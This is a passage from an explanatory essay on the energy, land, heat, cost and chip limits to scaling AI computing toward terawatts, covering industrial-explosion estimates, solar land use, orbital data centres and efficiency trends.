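Money may be a tighter limit than any of these. If a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $40 billion, a round figure close to recent industry estimates, 15 TW would cost $600 trillion, about five years of world economic output. The technology companies spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, a record.

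AI's power use has been growing much faster than the economy. If it doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 15 TW in nine years. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, and at that rate they would take about 30 years to reach 15 TW. Neither projection is reliable over such a period, but annual doubling already looks hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than the computing used to train leading models. Developers have made up the difference partly by using a larger share of the chips for single training runs and by training for longer, which they can't do indefinitely.

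Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that human labour limits industrial growth today, and that once robots can build robots and the factories that make them, the number of robots might double about once a year, and later faster still. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government records of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year.

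Such estimates depend heavily on how much of its output the economy reinvests. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $60 of goods a year after repairs. If the owners turn everything into more machines, the stock doubles in about 18 months. If people consume two-thirds of the goods, doubling takes nearly four years.

Averages also hide the slowest steps. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, and a shortage of one part can idle a factory that has all the others. Robots could dig faster and work all night, but mines would still need permits and concrete would still take time to set. Living things show that self-copying machinery can double within days, so physics permits much faster growth than industry has achieved. No one knows whether engineers can build anything comparable.

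The argument has a more basic weakness as evidence that machines could surpass humans, because it assumes machines that can already do all the work in mines and factories. It can help us estimate how many such machines there might eventually be, but not whether anyone will build the first one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three ways AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Software improvements have the shortest delays because they need no new factories. Abundant resources matter more to chip production.

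### Heat and land

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Spread over the whole planet, 15 TW is 0.03 watts per square metre, compared with about 4 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If people generated 1,200 TW from fusion or another source that adds energy to the Earth, the heat would come to about 2.4 watts per square metre and could eventually warm the planet by one or two degrees. Waste heat therefore limits computing at the Earth's surface, but the limit is about 80 times the power of the solar farms described here.

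Solar power affects temperature differently, because most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The added heat depends on how much darker the panels are than the surface they cover. Suppose a desert receives 200 watts per square metre and reflects 35 per cent of it, while panels reflect 10 per cent. Covering 1.5 million square kilometres would add about 75 TW of heat, five times the electricity produced. Averaged over the globe, that would be only 0.15 watts per square metre, although the effect on the desert itself would be noticeable.

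Competition for land will probably matter sooner. One per cent of all land is equal in area to about a tenth of the world's cropland. The best places for solar farms are flat, sunny and near cities, and many of these places are also the best for other uses. Berkeley Lab's *Utility-scale PV’s power (MW/acre) and energy (MWh/acre) density have improved significantly* (2022) warns that land may become more expensive as developers compete for good sites, unlike panels, which get cheaper as factories make more of them. More productive solar farms need less land for the same output, and the energy from each acre rose by 25 to 33 per cent from 2011 to 2019.

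American farmers use roughly 120,000 square kilometres to grow maize for ethanol, a very inefficient way to turn sunlight into fuel. Solar farms on the same land would yield about 1.2 TW, some 20 times what all data centres used in 2025. The obstacles to converting the land are politics and farm income, which can be as hard to overcome as a shortage of copper.

### Computing in orbit

A panel in orbit that always faces the Sun receives about seven times as much light as one at an average spot on the ground, and it needs no land, grid connection or large battery. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to launch a million data-centre satellites and Blue Origin 51,600, which worries astronomers who need dark skies. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), which sets out Google's plans, finds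 that power in orbit could cost about as much as power on the ground if launch prices fell to around $200 per kilogram. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $1,500 per kilogram, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon*.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Musk's claim that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. The arithmetic is correct. At 100 tons per rocket, this would require 27 launches a day, and reaching 15 terawatts would take 150 years.

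Cooling makes the figure of 100 kilowatts per ton hard to reach. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A surface at 27 °C emits at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so getting rid of 100 kilowatts would take about 110 square metres of two-sided radiator, on top of more than 300 square metres of solar panel. The radiator, panels and computers together would have to weigh one ton. Hotter radiators can be smaller, but they make it harder to keep the chips cool.

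Chips also fail. While training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours (Breakthrough Journal mistakenly says "every few minutes"). Cosmic radiation would cause more failures, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that operators can't normally repair hardware after launch. Tomaswick's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a paper by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who thinks such physical constraints will keep space-based AI from paying off for a long time. RenewEconomy's *Should we send data centres into orbit* estimates that orbital operators would have to charge $11.30 per watt each year, while customers would pay about $8.50. This estimate deserves little weight because it is one analyst's first attempt and an AI model did much of the work.

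Even if all this engineering succeeded, moving computers to orbit would ease the shortage of electricity, which matters less than the shortage of chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000. If a company uses one for four years, the chip costs $8,500 a year, while electricity for the chip and its share of the building costs about $1,300 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free sunlight would save roughly an eighth of the total, not counting the cost of launch. Orbit would become much more attractive if people wanted hundreds of terawatts of computing, because the satellites would take up no land and most of their heat would go straight into space.

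### How much abundance surpassing humans would take

Sunlight, silicon and land are abundant today, but memory, grid connections and finished chips are scarce. A few years of factory building could ease those shortages only if demand stays near its present scale. Building terawatts of computing would take decades at ordinary rates of industrial growth, though machines may need far less power than that to surpass people.

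Ostrovsky expects that if trends continue, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. That is more than any American power station produces, but solar farms could supply it from about 1,000 square kilometres, a square 32 kilometres on each side. If a system that surpasses people at most tasks is possible and needs a training run of that size, one wealthy company could probably get the energy. Terawatts would matter for running many such systems, since one for every living person would take 18 terawatts at 2.2 kilowatts each.

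Better efficiency would reduce both requirements. The IEA reports that advances in software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divided the accuracy of models small enough for a personal computer by the power they drew, and found that this ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware 1.7. The ratio measures how efficiently machines can do what larger models already could, but it is a poor measure of new abilities because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

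Chips themselves improve more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate that would cut the power needed for a fixed amount of computing tenfold in about seven years. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40 per cent figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29 per cent a year and a tenfold fall in nine years. At either rate, ordinary digital chips would approach their practical minimum energy use in roughly 30 years. A builder content with a fixed level of ability could wait a decade and need about a tenth of the land and power. So far, the companies have instead used each gain in efficiency to run larger models for more people, and their total electricity use has kept rising.
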